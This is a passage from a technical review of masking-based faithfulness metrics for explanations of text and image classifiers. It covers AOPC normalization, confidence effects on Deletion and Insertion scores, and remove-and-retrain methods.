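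To choose B, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and keep doubling it until the limits stop changing. A value of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but AG-News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, needed 1,000. They suspect that some of its words have to be removed together before the prediction changes. A narrow search can get the limits wrong in such cases. In the OR model, for example, no single mask affects the output, so with B = 1 the first choice is a guess. If the guess is x₃, the highest AOPC found is 0.40 instead of 0.60, and the Shapley ranking gets a normalized score of 3.7 on a scale that should end at 1.

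### The upper limit as an attack

The search for the upper limit is a search for the most damaging masking order. It is therefore an attack on the model, by an attacker who may only mask features and must eventually mask all of them. A model that falls apart after a few well-chosen masks has a high upper limit, and a model with strong masking robustness has a low one. Rearranging the formula shows where this enters the raw score:

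AOPC = lowest + normalized AOPC × (highest − lowest)

For a given input, the lower and upper limits of AOPC depend only on the model, and the normalized score shows where the explanation falls between them. Raw AOPC combines the limits and the normalized score into one number, so it can rise because the explanation improved or because the model became more fragile. Reporting the upper limit next to the normalized score would let readers see which of these happened.

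This separation fails when masking has almost no effect in any order. The limits are then nearly equal, and dividing by the small difference between them magnifies noise. For example, if a classifier correctly labels a harmless comment as harmless with the same confidence under every mask, the limits are identical and the score can't be rescaled.

Masking fidelity has the same problem, but worse, because it counts only changes of class. No masking order flips Model B's prediction, so its highest and lowest fidelity are both 0, and normalizing would divide 0 by 0. Edin and colleagues suspect that scores based on flips share AOPC's weakness, since a model that relies on fewer features tends to flip sooner, but they don't test this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still measures comprehensiveness by how often the prediction changes, although it includes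 a random baseline that masks about as many tokens.

The idea for the beam search came from Zhou and Shah (2022), who used it to produce explanations in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They reasoned that if a masking score measures the quality of an explanation, one could search directly for the explanation that scores best. They tested this on a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews, searching for the order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of five standard methods, and 0.218 for a random order. Even with B = 100, it was slightly faster than LIME.

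An order found this way might score well because the model reacts oddly to particular half-masked sentences. To check, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the words' ranks, so that some words changed places. If the high scores had depended on those reactions, they should have fallen sharply. Comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than for the other methods, but it was still the highest after many swaps. Zhou and Shah conclude that the search overfits to the model only slightly, if at all.

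They also tested the search on texts with planted clues. They gave each review a random label, then inserted or replaced words to match it, so that a classifier could succeed only by using those words. When the clue was a single inserted word, the search always ranked it first. When they replaced words throughout the reviews of both classes, only 60% of the search's top-ranked words were clues, compared with 65% for Shapley values. An explanation can therefore have a normalized AOPC of 1.00, meaning that no other order would have done more damage, and still be less faithful than one with a lower score.

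### Rankings before and after normalization

Edin and colleagues then measured the limits of twelve public classifiers built on BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Each was trained on one of five datasets: AG-News, SNLI, and the sentiment datasets Yelp, IMDB and SST-2. The team used eight explanation methods. They computed exact limits on 339 Yelp reviews and 66 SST-2 sentences with at most twelve features each, and used beam search on 400 to 1,000 longer texts from each dataset.

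On the short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for that RoBERTa but poor for that BERT. The two classifiers also had different training data, so architecture may not be the only reason their limits differ.

To see how much this matters, they ranked the models by raw and by normalized AOPC and measured how well the two rankings agreed, then did the same for the explanation methods. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

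| Longer texts from | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.25 means that more than a third of the pairs of models swapped order, and 0.87 means that about one in fifteen did. Edin and colleagues write that normalization can radically change the results, which is fair for comprehensiveness on AG-News and for sufficiency on Yelp and SST-2. But most of the disputed claims about robustness rely on comprehensiveness on the three sentiment datasets, and that ranking of models barely changed.

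They also say that the correlations are lower for models than for methods on every dataset, but this doesn't hold for sufficiency on SNLI, where normalization left the ranking of models unchanged while some methods swapped places. The SNLI and AG-News results cover only three models each, so one swap in the ranking can change the correlation a lot.

Normalization made more difference on short texts. The explanation method DecompX follows each word's contribution through all the layers of a network. On the short Yelp reviews, for example, it scored 0.61 on one model and 0.51 on another before normalization. Afterwards it scored 0.69 and 0.84, so the second model now had the higher score.

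Edin and colleagues think that length hides part of the problem. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so the output stays roughly the same once the important ones are gone, and these later steps dominate the average. Adding 96 irrelevant features to their linear models would nearly close the gap, raising comprehensiveness from 0.75 to 0.990 for the spread model and from 0.90 to 0.996 for the concentrated one. But the gap doesn't shrink when it comes from a head start for one class. With 90 neutral words added to the ten-word review, Model A would score 0.71 and Model B 0.26, slightly further apart than before.

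The method rankings are stable partly because multiplying a score by a positive number and adding a constant can't change how it ranks explanations, as long as both numbers depend only on the model and the input. Shanklin and colleagues rely on the same principle when they rewrite faithfulness scores in a common form. Normalization rescales each text's scores in this way, so methods can change places only when researchers average over several texts.

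For example, suppose method P beats method Q by 0.10 on a text where AOPC has a range of 0.2, and loses by 0.15 on a text where the range is 0.8. Q has the higher average AOPC. After normalization, P wins by 0.50 on the first text and loses by 0.19 on the second, so P has the higher average. Edin and colleagues recommend raw AOPC for comparing methods on a single model, and the high correlations support this, but averages can still depend on how much weight each text gets.

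### The gap that normalization leaves

Normalization barely reduced one large difference. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX scored 0.63 on the BERT trained on IMDB and 0.29 on the RoBERTa trained on the same data. The normalized scores were 0.75 and 0.44, so the gap shrank from 0.34 to 0.31. The other methods also scored much lower on this RoBERTa.

The normalized score measures each explanation against what was possible on the same model, so a narrow range can't explain this. The beam search found masking orders that damaged RoBERTa much more than the explanations' orders did. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa doesn't fit the assumptions behind the explanation methods, many of which treat words as if they contributed independently. They say confirming this would require looking inside the model.

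The AND model's Shapley values are correct but score only 0.73, so a normalized score below 1.00 doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. If RoBERTa's predictions often depend on several words together, even a correct attribution might not give the most damaging order for masking words. Researchers could test this on texts of up to twelve words by computing exact Shapley values from all the masked versions. If these also scored low, the way RoBERTa combines words would be the likelier cause. If they scored close to 1.00, the low scores would come from the approximations that LIME and other methods make.

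Alternatively, the search may have found orders that exploit accidents in half-masked reviews, which would raise the upper limit and lower every normalized score. Zhou and Shah saw little sign of this in the RoBERTa they tested, which is also one of Edin and colleagues' twelve models, but they didn't test the one trained on IMDB.

The results for GPT-2 show that normalization can't correct for a bad choice of mask. GPT-2 has no placeholder for a missing word, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text marker. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency then came out about the same, so it made little difference whether they masked the most or the least important words first. They suspect that a marker in mid-sentence makes the input so unlike GPT-2's training data that the output changes whichever word it replaces.

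Yoo and Qi's suggestion that RoBERTa is less interpretable than BERT therefore holds up better after the correction than one might expect, at least for this pair of models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that rankings from current explanation methods are further from the most damaging order on RoBERTa than on BERT.

### The eleven studies that compared models

Edin and colleagues question eleven studies. Five tried to make models more interpretable through training, including those by Chen and Ji, Li and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Bhalla and colleagues. Two trained models to explain themselves, one built explanation into a network's architecture, and three examined explanation methods in different settings, such as on unfamiliar data. Yoo and Qi made the same kind of comparison but aren't on the list.

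None of the twelve public classifiers that Edin and colleagues used comes from these studies, so they haven't shown that any particular study's conclusion is false. They also say that normalization is necessary even for models that differ only in their random seed, but their twelve models include no such pair. How doubtful each study's conclusion is depends on its other evidence.

Li and colleagues' results for a random order show how much of an improvement can come from the model. Their version of sufficiency is reversed, so higher is better. On Amazon reviews of musical instruments, REGEX training raised it from 0.17 to 0.58 when integrated gradients chose the words to keep, and from 0.16 to 0.52 when the choice was random. Most of the gain therefore came from the model getting better at classifying fragments. Scaled attention gained more than the random choice did, and its lead grew from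 0.18 to 0.30.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, provide less of this kind of check. They trained language models with a penalty for paying attention to words that a keyword-finding algorithm had not picked out. Their main results use the share of tokens they had to remove before the predicted class changed, which is one minus masking fidelity. This share was smaller for the new models in 19 of 20 comparisons. On a dataset about medical trials, for instance, it fell from 25% to 14% with attention as the explanation. Chrysostomou and Aletras concluded that the new models' explanations were more faithful.

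Li and colleagues report only one random-order result for each dataset, rather than separate results for the ordinary and new models, so we can't tell whether the new models would have flipped sooner whichever words they removed. They also trained new classifiers on only the selected words, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on flips. Classifiers trained on the new models' words were significantly better on two of the five datasets and about equally good on the other three. This suggests a real improvement, but a smaller one than the 19 wins out of 20 imply.

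The limits that Edin and colleagues computed don't apply directly to every study on their list. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, search for the best set of words and average their scores over a few fixed amounts of text, from 5% to 50%. Li and colleagues also use a few fixed amounts. Normalizing such scores would require limits computed for the same amounts, since a set of words that does the most damage at 10% may have little effect on an average over every step.

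The problem also extends to images. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) asked whether robust image classifiers are easier to explain. They developed a score that involves adding a faint copy of the attribution map to the image several times, rather than removing pixels. They treated the map that made accuracy fall fastest as the most faithful. They compared an ordinary network, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions.

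A network that resists small changes tends to do badly on such a score, even with a good map. Nielsen and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing each network's accuracy by its accuracy when they add random noise instead of a map. After this correction, they found no general tendency for robust networks to be more explainable across six explanation methods and four datasets, although the Bayesian networks did best with plain gradients. But random noise rarely changes an image in the direction that harms a network most, so this correction only accounts for how well a network copes with typical noise. Edin and colleagues' normalization corrects for the worst order a search can find.

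## Why Deletion and Insertion rank the same image models in opposite order

Deletion and Insertion rank ordinary and adversarially trained image networks in opposite order. Both scores test whether an explanation has found the pixels that matter, so a network with better explanations should do better on both. Much of the contradiction comes from how confident each network is on the unmasked image.

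### Twelve networks and four scores

The main evidence comes from Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional architectures, all trained on ImageNet. Two more networks learned from both ordinary and attacked images, by a method called AdvProp, which made twelve in all. The team explained the predictions with nine attribution methods from three families:

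- Gradient-based methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values.
- CAM-based methods: CAM and Grad-CAM, which combine the outputs of a late layer into a coarse heat-map.
- Perturbation-based methods: LIME, RISE and two methods that search for the region with the most influence on the output.

For each architecture, the main test used 2,000 images that both versions classified correctly. Besides Deletion and Insertion, Nourelahi and colleagues used two localization scores, which compare the map with a human-drawn box around the labelled object. In the Pointing Game, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. For weakly supervised localization, the researchers draw a second box around the brightest part of the map, and the map succeeds if the two boxes overlap on more than half of the area they cover together.

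CAM doesn't work on two of the architectures, which leaves 43 comparisons between an ordinary network and its robust counterpart under the same explanation method. In all 43, the robust network has the better Deletion score and the ordinary network has the better Insertion score.

The localization scores differ from both the Deletion and Insertion results. Robust networks did significantly better with gradient-based methods. In the Pointing Game, for example, the plain gradients of ResNet-50 succeeded on 64.5% of images after ordinary training and 86.2% after adversarial training. But integrated gradients on AlexNet fell from 43.9% to 36.7% on the box-overlap test. Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference between ordinary and robust networks with the other two families of methods.

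A developer who wants a map that finds the object may not need a robust network. Grad-CAM succeeded in the Pointing Game on about 92% of images for both versions of ResNet-50, a higher rate than the robust network's gradients achieved.

### Why a less confident network has lower curves

On the images that both versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly, the ordinary network gave the right class an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one gave it 0.56. If a network never gives the class a high probability, the areas that Deletion and Insertion measure will both be small, however good the explanation is. A small area is a good score on Deletion but a bad one on Insertion.

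A simplified calculation, which isn't in the paper, isolates the effect. Suppose each network's probability falls linearly from its starting value to zero as pixels are removed, and rises back along the same line as they are restored. The two explanations are then equally good, because each removes the same share of its network's starting confidence at every step.

| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Better score |
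|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.89 | 0.56 | |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.445 | 0.280 | Robust |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.445 | 0.280 | Ordinary |
| AOPC (higher is better) | 0.445 | 0.280 | Ordinary |
| Any of the three, divided by the starting probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

AOPC gives the ordinary network a better score because a probability that starts at 0.56 can't fall by more than 0.56. It therefore ranks the networks in the opposite order from Deletion, although the two metrics normally rank explanations of a single network the same way.

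The real scores follow confidence closely. Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between networks' average confidence and their average Deletion score, and a correlation of 0.78 for single images. Insertion and Deletion scores also had a correlation of 0.86 with each other, which should have been negative if they agreed about which explanations were good. In one example, the CAM maps of the ordinary and robust GoogLeNets for a photograph of a pay phone look much alike, but the robust network's map scores better on Deletion and the ordinary network's on Insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs.

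The AdvProp networks help separate confidence from robustness. They kept about 70% accuracy under attack, against less than 1% for the ordinary ResNet-50, but were just as confident, at 0.90 and 0.91. Their Deletion scores were 0.121 and 0.112, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.108. The advantage on Deletion therefore disappeared when a network was robust but still confident. These results cover only one architecture, and the accuracy under attack is surprisingly high, since the ResNet-50 trained only on attacked images reached just 36%.

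*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures. The robust networks were generally less confident, even on unattacked images. Two architectures had unusually low confidence whether or not they were trained for robustness, so changing the architecture could also change Deletion and Insertion scores without changing the quality of the explanations.

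### What remains after dividing by confidence

Nourelahi and colleagues don't correct their scores for confidence, but their published averages allow a rough correction. The last two columns of this table divide each network's average score by its average confidence. In every cell, the ordinary network comes first and the robust one second.

| | Confidence | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion ÷ confidence | Insertion ÷ confidence |
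|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.074 / 0.030 | 0.582 / 0.333 | 0.094 / 0.073 | 0.74 / 0.81 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.073 / 0.051 | 0.632 / 0.428 | 0.094 / 0.104 | 0.81 / 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 / 0.56 | 0.108 / 0.057 | 0.727 / 0.496 | 0.121 / 0.102 | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.135 / 0.054 | 0.780 / 0.579 | 0.150 / 0.082 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.086 / 0.034 | 0.611 / 0.338 | 0.099 / 0.083 | 0.70 / 0.82 |

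The contradiction mostly disappears. The robust network now has the better Insertion score for all five architectures, although the gap for DenseNet-161 is small enough that rounding could explain it. It keeps the better Deletion score for every architecture except GoogLeNet.

The corrected Insertion scores also fit the localization results. The robust network scores better in all 15 comparisons with gradient-based methods, while the ordinary network scores better in seven of eight with CAM-based methods and 12 of 20 with perturbation-based methods. Two very different tests therefore suggest that adversarial training mainly improves gradient-based explanations.

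Corrected Deletion scores don't show this pattern. For ResNet-50, the robust network still scores better with Grad-CAM, RISE and LIME, possibly because its confidence drops quickly whichever pixels are blanked. Scores for pixels deleted in random order would test this explanation, but Nourelahi and colleagues don't report any.

Researchers often combine the two scores by subtracting Deletion from Insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and *Learn to Rank* (2026) do this to compare explanation methods. Subtraction doesn't remove the effect of confidence, because halving the height of both curves also halves the difference between them. In Nourelahi and colleagues' data, the difference is 0.62 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.44 for the robust one, and the ordinary network also scores higher for the other four architectures. Dividing by confidence gives the robust network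 the higher score for all five.

Dividing by confidence is only a rough correction. It has the problem of dividing one average by another, and it also assumes that a less confident network has the same curve as a confident one, only lower. That assumption fails if we halve all of Model A's totals from the ten-word review before converting them into probabilities. The model makes the same predictions from the same words, but its starting probability drops from 0.98 to 0.88 and its AOPC from 0.64 to 0.47. Dividing AOPC by the starting probability gives 0.66 for the original and 0.53 for the halved version, so a gap remains. Masking fidelity stays at 0.80 because the class changes at the same point, and normalized AOPC stays at 1.00.

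A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reports that the calibration errors of popular ImageNet classifiers vary a lot with how much of the image is masked, so a correction based only on the complete image can't account for this variation. The paper's method, ReCalX, adjusts confidence according to the amount of masking, and it improved the explanations of every model in the study on both of the paper's measures.

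### Whether the labelled object is the right answer

Localization scores avoid the confidence problem because they don't use the network's probabilities. They rely instead on the assumption that the network bases its prediction on the object people labelled. If the network recognizes ships by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water and will therefore score poorly.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, checked what networks rely on without using maps. They collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, then added noise either to the object or to everything around it. To compare networks that cope differently with noise in general, they calculated

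Relative foreground sensitivity = (accuracy with noisy background − accuracy with noisy object) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a))

where a is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap that a network with that average could have. A high value means that noise on the object does much more damage than noise around it.

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any group, well below ordinary ResNets. Adversarial training had shifted their reliance towards the background. But Moayeri and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects by similar amounts, on average, in all the groups. So ordinary and adversarially trained networks could differ in what they use, even though Nourelahi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM locates objects equally well in both.

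Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found almost no shift with a different test. They evaluated 326 ImageNet networks, including 11 matched pairs of one ordinarily trained and one adversarially trained network. They replaced each image's background with one from another class and measured how much accuracy fell. On a scale where 1 means the background made no difference, the ordinary networks averaged 0.94 and the adversarially trained ones 0.93. Swapping a background removes misleading clues as well as helpful ones, whereas noise damages the picture, so the two tests may measure different kinds of reliance.

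Neither study found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on the object. Robust networks' gradients probably localize the object better for another reason, such as the reduced feature leakage that Shah and colleagues saw in BlockMNIST. If so, the gradients of a robust network are better explanations of its predictions, but the features it relies on are no closer to those a person would use.

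Attention maps can also line up with objects even when the network relies less on those objects. Earlier work had found that the maps closely follow the outlines of objects in networks that learn their features without labels. Hesse and colleagues tested such networks after giving them only a new final layer for ImageNet. The networks scored 0.88 on the background test, against 0.93 for ordinary networks. Hesse and colleagues suggest that attention maps may not be reliable explanations.

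Objects in photographs also tend to be large and near the middle, so they are easy to find. Nourelahi and colleagues cite a result in which using the same simple blob for every image, without any network, scored about 52% on ImageNet's box-overlap test. To make the test harder, they left out images in which the box covered more than half of the picture. Boxes are also imprecise because they include some background. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) found that CAM-based methods got the highest scores when scored against boxes. After using exact object outlines instead, the paper concluded that those high scores came mostly from the box test being too easy.

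In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) separate localization from faithfulness in a medical example. They trained two versions of a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. One version had ordinary training, while the other also had to produce similar Grad-CAM maps for an image and a flipped or cropped copy of it. Neither version used radiologists' outlines of the tumours in training.

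| | Ordinary training | With consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing Game (higher is better) | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour (higher is better) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF, which removes whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization improved, but the three masking scores gave conflicting results on faithfulness. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting localization and faithfulness separately. Their dataset supports this, because other researchers had found that tumour type can be predicted from parts of these scans outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right about 94% of the time, but the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Those maps may be poor explanations, or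 they may correctly show that the networks had learned a shortcut that a doctor would want to know about.

The masking scores may disagree because the two networks differ in confidence. Insertion and Deletion both rose by 0.05, as we would expect if the second network were simply more confident than the first, but Akter and colleagues report only accuracy, not confidence. The change could also be chance, since both scores varied by about 0.07 between groups of patients.

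### Comparing rankings instead of probabilities

Another approach is to keep the masks but ignore the size of the drop. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, developed a score for comparing networks after arguing that Deletion-style tests can't do this, because a change in calibration alone can change the result. They note that other researchers had tried to avoid the problem by testing only the 250 images that each network classified most confidently, but those images may not be typical. Their own procedure has four steps:

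1. Train the network a little further on its usual images, with one random patch blanked out in half of them, so that a missing patch is no longer unfamiliar.
2. Divide each test image into 16 patches. Blank out one patch at a time and record how far the network's total for the correct class falls, before the network converts totals into probabilities.
3. Add up the attributions inside each patch.
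4. Calculate the rank correlation between the drops and the attributions, and average it over all the images.

The score is 1 if the explanation ranks the patches in the same order as their drops. Halving every total also halves every drop, which leaves the order unchanged, so a network can't improve its score by becoming more or less confident. With words in place of patches, Models A and B from the ten-word review would both score 1, because removing a word lowers both totals by the same amount. An explanation that used the single-patch drops themselves would score 1 on any network where the drops differ, so a fragile network and a robust one have the same maximum score.

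On an ordinary ResNet-50, the best general-purpose method, a version of integrated gradients, scored only 0.25. Most methods scored higher on VGG16, an older network, and lower on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Scores fell as ResNets became deeper or wider, and rose when Hesse and colleagues removed the ResNets' normalization layers and bias terms. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores.

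The highest score, 0.797, came from BagNet-33, which classifies an image by combining evidence from many small areas. Removing one patch at a time shows nearly everything about how a network uses its evidence if it mostly adds up separate pieces, but much less if patches matter mainly in combination. Edin and colleagues' OR model, in which either feature of a pair is enough, is an extreme case. Removing any one of its four features changes nothing, so there are no differences to rank and the score is undefined. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores combinations, and argue that any explanation has to simplify.

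*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares architectures using Deletion and Insertion, with RISE as the common explanation method because it needs only a network's outputs. Using a common method helps show whether a difference in scores comes from the networks or from a method that suits one architecture better. But it can't correct for differences in the networks' confidence. In Nourelahi and colleagues' data, RISE has an Insertion score of 0.819 on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.469 on the robust one.

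Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers. One of their measures, faithfulness correlation, compares attributions with changes in the output, so it depends less on a network's overall confidence, but it barely distinguished the explanation methods. They also found the best methods for convolutional networks were often not the best for transformers, so it is risky to rank networks using only one explanation method.

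These comparisons concern architecture more than robustness, and Hesse and colleagues' benchmark results include no adversarially trained networks. Adding them would take some care because the extra training in the first step uses ordinary images, which would probably make a robust network less robust before the test began. Researchers could adversarially perturb the images during that training too, and check each network's accuracy under attack before and after it.

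## What a model's response to masked inputs can show

Hesse and colleagues train each network on images with missing patches before they score its explanations. Without this step, a network's output on a masked image may reveal little about how it processes a complete one. A masking score could then distinguish a fragile model from a robust one based on inputs that neither would receive in ordinary use.

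Masking "wonderful" in a review removes the word and also leaves a placeholder or a gap. Either change could make the model's confidence collapse, so a collapse alone doesn't show that the model needed the word, even though the same network, with the same weights, processes both versions. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate the two causes, but only some of them also stop the score from favouring fragile models.

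### How far masking moves a text

Crothers and colleagues measured how far out of distribution masked texts are for BERT and RoBERTa. They averaged the token vectors in each model's second-to-last layer to get one embedding per text, then compared the embeddings before and after masking. The film reviews in their sample averaged 12 tokens, and masking two tokens moved the embeddings far outside the region that unmasked reviews occupy. Masking two tokens had much less effect on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens, but flipping the prediction on a long comment usually requires masking many more.

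As the number of masks grew, the embeddings also became more alike, presumably because the same placeholder filled more of each text. On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's embeddings moved less than BERT's. Crothers and colleagues suggest this may explain why RoBERTa's predictions rarely flipped there.

The climate tweets make that explanation less convincing. With half of an average tweet masked, the centre of RoBERTa's embeddings moved by 0.34 on a cosine scale and BERT's by 0.46, yet RoBERTa had the higher masking fidelity. Distances inside two different networks may not be comparable. A model can also still respond sensibly to unfamiliar text, so distance alone doesn't show that the response is meaningless.

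*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) tests this more directly. When every token is masked, the best guess is usually the most common class. On average, RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary training did worse than if they had always made that guess. Developers usually pretrain such models with 12% or 15% of tokens masked, but masking scores can involve masking up to 100%, so heavily masked inputs differ from the pretraining data.

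### Masking the data and training a new model

One remedy ignores the original model's reaction to masks and trains new models that are used to them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
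3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after replacing random pixels.

An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of complete ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. Networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the altered images, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

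Under ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only two of the methods tested clearly beat it, and both combine the attribution maps from many noisy copies of an image.

ROAR largely stops the score from favouring fragile models, because the original model contributes only a ranking. Models A and B from the ten-word review have identical attributions, so they would get identical scores. Kim et al. and Shah et al. also trained new networks when they compared ordinary and robust image classifiers.

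The drawback of ROAR is that it no longer tests the original model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a classifier recognizes horses by a watermark and ignores the horse. A correct explanation ranks the watermark first, but removing the watermark may not hurt a new network, which can learn to recognize the horse instead. The correct explanation then gets a poor score.

Hooker and colleagues get a similar result in an artificial example they use to support retraining. Each input has 16 features. Four carry information about the label, and all 16 contain noise from a shared source. They removed the features in what they regard as the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they reached the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad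 ranking a high score.

But a least-squares model like theirs gives the 12 features real weight, because it can use them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. So the original model did depend on them. Retraining correctly shows where the information about the label is, but it misidentifies which features the original model used.

ROAR also has trouble with redundancy. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a review that calls the movie "great" and says the writer "liked" it. After "great" is masked, a new model can still use "liked". The paper's recursive version of ROAR masks a tenth of the tokens, trains a new model, computes a new explanation from that model and then masks the next tenth. A faithful explanation of the second model should point to "liked".

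Their score measures the area between two performance curves, one for random masking and one for masking in the explanation's order. It is given as a percentage of the area for an explanation whose first masks destroy all the information. A score of zero or below means the explanation did no better than chance. The table compares RoBERTa with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. SST contains film reviews, and bAbI-3 is an artificial question-answering task.

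| | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, BiLSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SST | 7.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

Which architecture looks easier to explain depends on the task and the explanation method. On SST, RoBERTa is well ahead with gradients and slightly behind with integrated gradients. Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case. They also note that their score describes an architecture rather than one trained model. Using it to judge adversarial training would mean repeating that training after every round of masking.

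Retraining can also create new clues. The researchers compute each explanation for the correct label, so they mask "bad" mainly in negative reviews. A visible "bad" then suggests that the review is positive, and the retrained model can learn this. They argue that such clues can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

### Training the model to expect masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid replacement models by training the classifier on masked text from the start. They leave half the texts in each batch unmasked. For each of the others, they pick a rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. Hase and colleagues had earlier trained models with fixed amounts of masking.

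Across 16 datasets, this training didn't reduce RoBERTa's performance on complete texts, although it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. On fully masked texts, the classifiers now did about as well as always guessing the most common class. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also compared the classifiers' internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. Only the classifiers trained with masks consistently passed this check for unfamiliar inputs. Failing the check is good evidence that an input is unfamiliar, though passing doesn't prove the input is familiar.

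They then scored explanations as in recursive ROAR, but used the same model throughout. On film reviews, gradients scored 40% and integrated gradients 45%, compared with 26% and 33% under recursive ROAR. They treat this comparison cautiously because the models differ and recursive ROAR leaks the correct label.

A fragile model can gain an unfair advantage when its output changes merely because a placeholder is unfamiliar. Familiar masks remove that advantage but not the others. Model B from the ten-word review starts its sum at +2, so it gives an empty review an 88% chance of being positive. That would be correct if 88% of the reviews in its training data were positive, and Model A's 50% would be correct if its data were split evenly between the classes. Both models would then respond correctly to a fully masked text, but Model A would still have a masking fidelity of 0.80 and Model B would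 still have 0.

A classifier trained on masked Wikipedia comments should learn to label a string of placeholders harmless, since most of the comments are harmless. It would then probably stop changing its prediction from "harmless" to "toxic" as words are masked, which would lower its masking fidelity.

A classifier that is used to masks in general can also be easy to mislead with well-chosen ones. When Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used Zhou and Shah's beam search to look for the most damaging masking order, the score on film reviews reached 187%. The score can exceed 100% because masking only the words that support the correct class leaves those that support the wrong one, and accuracy falls below what the classifier gets with no text at all. Some of the changed answers may be reasonable, as in the ten-word review without its praise. But a model that such masks mislead more easily can still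 score higher than one they mislead less easily.

### When preparing for masks changes the model

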